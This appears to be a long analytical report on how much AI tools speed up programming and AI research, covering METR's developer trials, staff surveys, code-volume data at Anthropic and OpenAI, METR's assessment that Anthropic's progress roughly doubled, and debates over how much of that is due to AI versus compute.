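Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the experiment for METR and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on the same project for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When they could use AI, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

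Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, a task speedup of 0.84 (1/1.19). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved them 20%.

Because the programmers in the METR trial described each task before the coin flip, wordier code or a habit of splitting one change into several could not make AI look better. Earlier studies that counted lines of code, commits (saved changes to a program) or pull requests had found 14% to 51% more output with AI. Two earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found speedups of 56% and 21%. The more favorable results in these earlier studies are more likely due to easier tasks or looser measures than to AI becoming less useful as models improved.

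The METR trial was also a hard test for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions, and the programmers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that later models might speed up the same programmers, and many of the likely causes were specific to this setting. The result is good evidence about skilled people working on mature software with the AI of early 2025, but much weaker evidence about AI research, even in the same months, because much of the code researchers write is for a single experiment.

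### A trial that became hard to repeat

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers (ten of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones in 4% less, which are task speedups of 1.22 and 1.04. Both estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the returning programmers runs from 38% less time to 9% more. The first trial's interval ran from 2% more to 39% more, so the two overlap slightly.

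The new figures, which METR considers unreliable, suggest that AI went from slowing this group down to speeding it up within a year. The main problem is that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part, because the coin flip would rule out AI for half their tasks. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided listing work that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave programmers less reason to take part.

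A trial understates the speedup if programmers withhold the tasks that AI helps with most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI doesn't help with five of them and makes the other five three times as fast, so the total falls from 20 hours to 13.3, a speedup of 1.5. If the programmer keeps four of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only six remain. Their total falls from 12 hours to 10.7, and the measured speedup is about 1.13.

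METR thinks the distortion was smaller than it might have been, because only a minority of programmers and tasks seem to have dropped out. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the same data, supports the view that the missing tasks bias the estimated speedup downward. It estimates a speedup of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that the programmers expected AI to shorten most. The programmer who gained most was 25% faster. The withheld tasks were presumably even better suited to AI, but how much better is unknown because they are not in the data.

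Other problems arose during the trial. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the average time without AI came out too short. Programmers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken if they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the raw figures, but that the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary of the same winter's work, states more firmly that newer models cause "material acceleration". The interviews and the pattern of refusals support that statement better than the measured times do.

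In early 2025, people took part in the experiment even though they believed AI saved them a fifth of their time. By the end of the year, some refused to give up AI for half of their work, even when offered $50 an hour for work they chose themselves. This suggests that they had come to value AI more, but part of the change must be due to the lower pay, and people can enjoy using a tool that doesn't make them faster.

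### What people reported in 2026

Once people would no longer work without AI, researchers had to rely more on other kinds of evidence. METR (2026) used transcripts of Claude Code sessions to estimate how much faster seven of its technical staff completed tasks with AI in January 2026. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as fast, and were probably higher for people who ran several agents at once. The METR researcher who did the analysis calls them a soft upper bound on the real gain, because they cover only the tasks that people gave to an agent. If such tasks made up 30% of someone's old workload, even a 13-fold speedup on them would make the whole workload only 1.38 times as fast.

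METR's survey of 349 technical workers, which produced the value gains of 1.4 to 2 times, came a little later. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers, and it was far from random. Angels Den, in an article for start-up founders and investors, reports that about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and that METR paid about 70% of the participants.

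The survey took place in 2026, so its figure of 1.3 times for March 2025 relies on memory. The first METR trial was under way that month, and its participants worked more slowly with AI while believing they worked faster. This gives some reason to think the survey's earlier figure is too high, although the two groups did different work and slower work can produce better results. The later figure may also be too high, in which case the rise from 1.3 to 2 could be more accurate than either number. According to ClawdBytes (2026), METR suggests that companies also ask managers or productivity specialists, who may have a better view of what a team produces.

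Anthropic's staff reported the largest gains. According to Kwa, the median respondent to a company survey in March 2026 estimated a fourfold increase in their output. The next month, Anthropic published a system card describing Claude Mythos Preview and its safety tests. In it, Anthropic judged that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress, and that AI helped mostly with engineering and little with research judgement.

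Under Kwa's weights for labour and compute, the fourfold labour uplift that staff reported would make research only 2.1 times as fast. That is close to the doubling that Anthropic ruled out, but still above it. If AI had made research 1.5 times as fast, for example, the labour uplift would have been about 2.1, roughly half of what staff reported. Anthropic has not published the method behind its judgement, so it isn't clear whether its estimate or the staff's is further off.

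Four of 18 respondents to a survey in the same system card thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness, according to METR (2026). METR finds such answers useful but hard to turn into a measure of acceleration.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents, which may be a better question than how much faster they feel. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as well as the full team without agents, the labour uplift is 1/0.6, or 1.67. The compute answer implies a smaller uplift, because under Kwa's weights a team needs a labour uplift of only 1.34 to make up for losing 30% of its compute.

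Both figures are far below Anthropic's 4. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues even in theory. Some may also have assumed they could still use older agents, and so valued only the newest agents' advantage over those. But the large difference suggests that self-reports depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### Eight times as much code

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the labour uplift at Anthropic is based on records of code rather than opinions, and those records cover several model generations. Compared with 2021–2024, contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per person in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times as much in the second. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff probably had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in the first of these quarters and Mythos Preview in the next. With a weight of one half on code,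 the three figures imply labour uplifts of about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. By these figures, an estimate of the uplift made in late 2025 would have been more than 40% too low by the middle of 2026.

The conversion from code to research looks fragile, because nobody knows how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and planning. The last section described this with the elasticity of substitution. Kwa shows that it makes surprisingly little difference once we know how much code people produce:

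| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup needed for 8× the code | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

If extra code is of little use by itself, sensible researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. To produce eight times as much code, they would need coding to be more than 20 times as fast, and they would have a lot of time left for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a speedup of about 4 is enough to produce that much code. The uplift is about 2.8 in both cases. The two estimates agree this closely only when code output has increased about 7.4 times, so the figure of 1.6 for late 2025 is less certain.

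The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but data from METR's first trial suggest that it may be worth less. Ten of the programmers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use it. Kwa takes a rough central value of 1.83. Dividing by that cuts Anthropic's increase from 8 times to 4.4, and the uplift to around 2.

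Wordier code can explain less of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code by late 2025, and Kwa has heard that Mythos is not much wordier than earlier models. If so, most of the rise from 2.5 to 8 reflects more functionality, though the company may not have needed all of it. Kwa's examples of such work, from METR, include a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one check. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time sensibly.

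### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use agents than about how much the agents help. Before June 2026, agents across its research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent can run all day on a task that it fails or that hardly matters, so this does not mean that agents multiplied the organisation's effective labour by 4.1.

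Spending has risen even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. This fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But spending also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

Adoption figures have a different weakness, which is that they soon reach their maximum. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reports that nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, its coding agent, up from roughly 40% in August 2025. That figure can barely rise further, however much the next model helps. The share of code written by AI, which is above 80% at Anthropic, has nearly the same problem.

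Success rates are a more relevant measure. OpenAI reported in November that, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without any human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

How much time this saves depends on how long people spend briefing the agent and checking its work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher has to do it from scratch whenever the agent fails. The table gives the resulting task speedup:

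| Time spent briefing and checking | Agent succeeds 23% of the time | Agent succeeds 46% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.21 | 1.68 |
| 60 minutes | 0.91 | 1.15 |

With an hour of checking, the same change in success rate turns a slowdown into a speedup. Something like this may have happened to the programmers in METR's trials, but that is a guess. The example also suggests that a speedup measured on one model can be misleading for the next, because a moderate improvement in reliability can change whether an agent is worth using.

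The rise from 23% to 46% depends on which tasks researchers gave to agents as well as on how much the models improved. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegated. If they learned to pick suitable tasks, the models improved less than the figures suggest, although the researchers still benefited. The models improved more than the figures suggest if researchers moved on to harder tasks of the same length. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

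Epoch AI studied OpenAI's programmers using the public code of Codex itself. It had language models estimate how long each accepted change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours' worth of such work. A year later, 8% did. If the estimates are right, AI must have contributed to the work on those days. Epoch AI treats the estimates only as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something simpler.

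### From code to finished software

All these records measure activity, and OpenAI itself expects overall progress to lag behind them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), an economic study of ordinary software, gives an idea of how large that gap can be. It followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and compared the output of those who adopted AI tools with that of similar programmers.

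The study is useful here because it applies one method to three generations of tools. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as someone types. The cumulative increase was 140% once programmers also had interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents that work largely on their own. An estimate based on autocomplete was therefore far too low for the later tools. But while interactive agents multiplied commits by 1.71, autonomous agents multiplied them by only a further 1.17. People had had less time to learn to use the newest tools, so that last figure may still rise.

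The 180% increase in commits led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, the finished versions that programmers publish for others to use. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the newest tools, with 741% more lines of code (8.4 times as much, close to the increase at Anthropic) but 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the parts of the process that still depend on people, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of only 0.25. This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's calculation. If the same elasticity applied between code and other work at Anthropic, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast to explain eight times as much code. AI researchers may be able to make better use of extra code than most programmers can, or much of the code they now write may be worth little. Both elasticities could also be right, since they don't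 measure exactly the same thing.

Releases are an imperfect measure of useful work, because a programmer might put more improvements into each one without publishing more often. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use, which may only mean that people have no more time to spend on apps. An AI company doesn't need to find customers for a better training method, but it does need to test the method, combine it with other changes and decide whether to use it in an expensive training run, and people still do much of that work. It would be a mistake to assume that research at AI companies gained only 30%, but a bigger mistake to treat the increase in code as an increase in research.

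### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

These studies measure different things and cannot be joined into a single curve. A line from METR's 0.84 in early 2025 through the survey's 2 to Anthropic's 4 in March 2026 would appear to show a nearly fivefold rise in a year, but it would go from timed tasks to the reported value of work to reported output, and from volunteers on open-source projects to the staff of an AI company. It makes more sense to compare older and newer figures that come from roughly the same method:

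| What the figures measure | Older figure | Newer figure | Older figure too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task speedup in METR's trials, returning programmers in the newer one | 0.84 (early 2025) | 1.22 (from August 2025) | 31% |
| Value of work in METR's survey | 1.3 (March 2025) | 2 (March 2026) | 35% |
| Labour uplift implied by Anthropic's code | 1.6 (late 2025) | 2.8 (mid-2026) | 44% |
| Commits on GitHub, autocomplete and interactive agents | 1.4 | 2.4 | 42% |
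| Commits on GitHub, interactive and autonomous agents | 2.4 | 2.8 | 14% |

Estimates that are a year old or come from the previous kind of tool tend to be too low for current tools, often by about a third. They are too low in every row, which is hard to explain away, but each figure is uncertain enough that the agreement on size is partly luck.

Some errors make estimates too high instead. Self-reports are the clearest example, since the programmers in the first trial reported saving time when they had lost it. Measuring output by the amount of code and counting only the tasks that people chose to give to AI also exaggerate the benefit. Some figures come from companies that sell the tools and have an interest in showing that the tools work.

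Estimates can also be too low because the models tested are old, because programmers who won't work without AI stay out of the trial, or because participants hold back the tasks best suited to AI. Task choice can distort results in either direction. It lowered the estimate in METR's second trial, where those tasks were missing, and raised it in the transcript analysis, which included only such tasks. People who are new to a tool may also get less out of it than they will later, and only 44% of the programmers in METR's first trial had used Cursor before.

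A bias in the estimates distorts the measured growth in speedup only if the bias changes over time. If people always exaggerated their gains by the same factor, a survey would give the wrong level of speedup but the right growth rate. In METR's trials the bias did change, because refusals and withheld tasks became more common as the tools improved, so the trials probably understate how much the speedup grew. Measuring the amount of code written could have the opposite effect. If each new model leads people to write more code that they barely need, the growth in code will increasingly overstate the growth in research.

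METR is considering several ways to make the comparison less biased. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade AI enthusiasts to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same tasks would prevent people from withholding the ones that suit AI, but they would no longer be doing their own work. METR could also assign each person to work with or without AI for the whole experiment, which would also address the withholding of tasks but make it even harder to recruit people willing to work without AI.

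## Whether AI progress has sped up and how much of that is due to AI

If AI helps researchers get several times as much done, the models they build should be improving faster than before. Outsiders can follow public benchmark scores, but they rarely see unreleased models or how much computing power goes into research. In the autumn of 2026, METR saw much more at Anthropic than outsiders usually do, and concluded that progress there was about twice as fast as before. How much of the increase came from AI is harder to establish.

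### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, although it saw how unreleased models had performed.

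METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for *well-specified* tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and METR said it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with its central judgement.

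The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty, and other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9.

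When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison would be misleading and 1.9 could still be right.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models, which make it hard to maintain that Anthropic made one large step with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone allow that account. By Mowshowitz's reading, adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

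METR relied more on other evidence than on AECI. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

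The hidden evidence might support a stronger case than AECI, as Mowshowitz suspects. But METR also writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what it showed overall. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for anything beyond the benchmark trend. This is better than relying on Anthropic's judgement alone, but much weaker than evidence anyone can check.

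METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on how the credit is divided. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted the reasons for METR's view of AI's share.

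In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press that, in METR's understanding, AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon. If METR is right about the cause of the speedup, AI that still depends on people has already sped up progress a great deal.

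### Other measures of the pace

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether AI capabilities in general have accelerated by comparing eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated this. This is a better test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can follow past scores closely and still predict badly.

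Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted individual measures almost as well, so the test can't rule out continuing acceleration.

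The fourth measure, based on a set of machine learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each problem and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models were released, so it could easily have missed a change.

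Reasoning models appeared in 2024, before coding agents could give researchers much help, and even in early 2025 the experienced programmers in METR's trial were slower with AI. The acceleration that Epoch AI found must therefore have begun mainly for reasons other than help from AI. Epoch AI mentions more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, both of which came in at about the same time. Since progress sped up this much in 2024 without much help from AI, the later doubling at Anthropic isn't by itself strong evidence that AI helped.

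METR's latest time horizons don't clearly show another acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year, and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. An analysis from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of compute.

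By November, the expected slowdown had not happened, but growth was no faster than at the start of the year. When ECI has risen steadily, time horizons have usually grown exponentially, so if ECI scores across the industry had begun rising twice as fast, time horizons should have begun doubling in about half the time. The comparison is rough because METR tested only public models in November, and some of the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic comes from unreleased ones. A trend fitted over a long period could also hide a recent change.

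The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were twice METR's estimate, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same.

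METR may have underestimated how fast models' time horizons are growing if the people it timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones. The harder tasks would then look too short relative to the easier ones, making newer models' horizons too low compared with older models'.

Some of the tasks METR added in November raise a different doubt, because they require judgement, which automatic tests rarely capture. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

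A model can do badly on these tasks and still be improving at them quickly. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but there is no long record of results on such tasks that would show whether the pace has changed. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures also consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the evidence for a general acceleration is much weaker than the evidence for one in these fields.

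### Reinforcement learning and the step to Mythos

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist gave the most direct alternative to METR's explanation in a post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The best ECI score of any developer began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Nostalgebraist looked at each developer separately and found that this change came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models and pulled ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's scores began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025.

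OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, by about the same factor. If coding agents had doubled the pace in 2025 on top of the change in 2024, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally did. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic a year later, shouldn't explain both accelerations.

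Nostalgebraist's explanation accounts for the lower estimate of 1.4 across all developers, since one company catching up would change its own trend more than the industry's. OpenAI has not sped up a second time, even though its researchers now use agents heavily. But they began doing so only in mid-2026, and any benefit would take months to appear in released models. Another acceleration at OpenAI over the next year would count strongly against nostalgebraist's explanation, unless it had another obvious cause.

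METR had internal data that nostalgebraist lacked, including measures of reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each area, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check whether the data rule out delayed gains from reinforcement learning. METR accepts that non-AI causes played a larger part at the beginning, and nostalgebraist could be right about late 2025 even if METR is right about October 2026.

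Trends in other measures can also mislead when two companies grow at different rates. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, without either company needing to speed up.

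Another possibility is that the step to Mythos explains much of the rise. Anthropic calculates that its AECI scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above the trend, which is within the usual error. If AI had made all of Anthropic's research much faster by then, one might have expected Opus 4.7 to benefit too.

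*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the jump may have come from Anthropic training a larger model. It adds that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the scores it calculates itself. If the jump came from extra compute, progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. METR's finding that training compute did not grow faster than before is evidence against the compute explanation, although one model can use more compute than its immediate predecessors without changing the long-run growth rate.

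The commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* to see how much such a jump could explain. A jump at Mythos, followed by scores rising 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. If Anthropic's researchers needed ten weeks with Mythos before their work began to show in the scores, the later rise is 1.69 times as fast. A jump alone doesn't fit, as METR also argues, so allowing for one reduces the estimated acceleration but doesn't eliminate it.

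dprkay also suggests that the pace for much of 2026 was about 1.5 times the old one and only recently reached 2. Rising in steps like this is roughly what the feedback loop would produce. With so few models and such large errors, however, the scores can't distinguish a series of increases from one increase, and dprkay accepts that the pattern could be noise.

Anthropic's researchers disagree about the cause. Of the 11 whom METR quotes, two mention hiring, and one calls it the biggest factor. Another prefers an explanation that Anthropic redacted, which METR describes only as a non-AI factor. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if the staff grew faster than before, because steady growth was already part of the old trend. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, but doesn't know whether that is faster than in earlier years.

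### Compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But most R&D compute goes to experiments rather than training, so Anthropic may still have run far more experiments.

Kwa's weights for labour and compute come from a simple model that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

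In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold labour uplift as AI tools being as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without them, including in meetings, reading and thinking. With R&D compute unchanged, the model gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times the progress. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much at the time.

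The same model supports a much lower estimate of AI's share of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. If AI doubles their effective labour and compute stays the same, progress is 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. Each additional chip is also worth 1.46 times as much to the company, because the researchers have more ideas to test.

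If the company can get more chips at the same price, it should keep adding them until an extra chip is worth no more than before. In Greenblatt's model, this happens when R&D compute has doubled too. Progress is then twice as fast, and in proportional terms labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI. AI's share falls to 44%, compute accounts for 36%, and the remaining 20% still comes from other causes.

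METR's interviews give the argument some support. One researcher said people could "spam 10 ideas" and see which worked. Another said they were now limited by ideas and compute rather than code. METR also said it saw no significant bottleneck in compute for experiments over the next year. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can keep adding R&D compute, in which case the lack of a bottleneck would depend on the extra chips.

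The 44% depends on several assumptions, the least realistic being that the price of compute is constant. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or divert them from training and customers, and each additional chip probably costs more to obtain. If that cost rises steeply, the company adds less compute and AI's estimated share is larger. But Tadepalli calculates that for AI to account for 80% and compute for 20%, the marginal cost would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of R&D compute.

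Tadepalli also assumes that Anthropic *adjusted its compute quickly*. For compute to account for only 20%, the company would have had to make less than a third of the ideal increase after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, since dividing up compute is one of the main decisions an AI company makes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave most of the capacity freed by restricting Astra to other models within a week, which suggests that compute can be moved quickly. However, moving chips between research projects is easier than taking them from paying customers.

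AI's share also depends on the weights given to labour and compute. With weights of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, AI would account for 90% of their joint contribution, or 72% of the whole acceleration. Tadepalli argues against such weights by citing Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's weight is below one half, and AI's share would be below 44%.

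Finally, Greenblatt's formula assumes that labour can partly replace compute. If it is harder to substitute one for the other, as the researchers' comments suggest, extra labour increases the need for extra compute. Tadepalli finds that AI's share would then stay below 75% even if the marginal cost of compute rose fourfold with every doubling.

Tadepalli shows that R&D compute could explain a large part of the acceleration, but doesn't measure how much of it Anthropic added. The 44% is a prediction of what a well-run company would do. METR saw confidential data on compute and still settled on 80%. If METR already counted extra R&D compute among the other causes, dividing its 80% again would subtract the effect of that compute twice.

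Which figure is right also depends on the question. If Anthropic added the chips because AI had given its researchers more to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. In that sense AI would be responsible for both, and METR's 80% could be right. The 44% figure better describes what AI would have contributed if Anthropic had kept its R&D compute on the old trend. Tadepalli concludes that if compute contributes this much, regulation that restricts R&D compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

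Extra compute also changes what the doubling implies about labour uplift. Greenblatt's formula covers only software, so the table gives one case in which software accounts for all progress and one in which it accounts for half, with training compute on its usual trend. Both cases assume that AI, together with any R&D compute added in response, caused the whole doubling:

| Software's share of progress | How much faster software must improve | Labour uplift needed if R&D compute stays on trend | Labour uplift needed if R&D compute grows with it |
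|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2× | 3.5 | 2 |
| Half | 3× | 7.4 | 3 |

Without data on R&D compute, the same doubling could reflect a labour uplift of anywhere from 2 to more than 7. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March lies within that range. Cotra writes that staff now informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. That is above every figure in the table, although the table leaves out Cotra's allowance for problems getting harder as research speeds up. METR's finding is therefore consistent with a large labour uplift but doesn't require one.

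### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public statements moved towards METR's estimate during 2026. In April, the company judged that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. In its August risk report, it described the speedup from AI as significant but still less than twofold. METR read a private version of that report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below twofold. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

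Brinsa reports that METR also did its own calculation from a leading indicator in the private version and got 1.97. METR thought the public report would have been more informative if it had described the speedup as about twofold. Chan and Huamani report that METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

None of the available measures can distinguish a speedup of 1.97 times from one of 2, or even 1.7. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has included a threshold for dramatic acceleration since July 2026. Cotra explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

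In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

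METR had found larger faults in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. That report relied partly on a staff survey that METR (2026) considered too small and poorly framed to support its conclusion, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but based on other evidence. By August, Anthropic was at least estimating the speedup from AI short of full automation.

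Whether Anthropic has met the second condition could depend on how it counts R&D compute. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI's own share of that increase is 44%, AI alone made progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic could then attribute much of the rest to compute and conclude that it had not reached the threshold, even if it added that compute only because AI gave its researchers many more experiments to run.

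## Whether forecasts of the speedup have been too low

Forecasters have misjudged AI's effect on research in both directions. To show that their forecasts are systematically too low, we would need reliable measurements of the outcomes and many forecasts, most of which fell below them. Few people have published a figure in advance for how much AI would speed up research. Many more have predicted benchmark scores or time horizons, which are only indirect evidence of the speedup.

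### Forecasts that METR's assessment overtook

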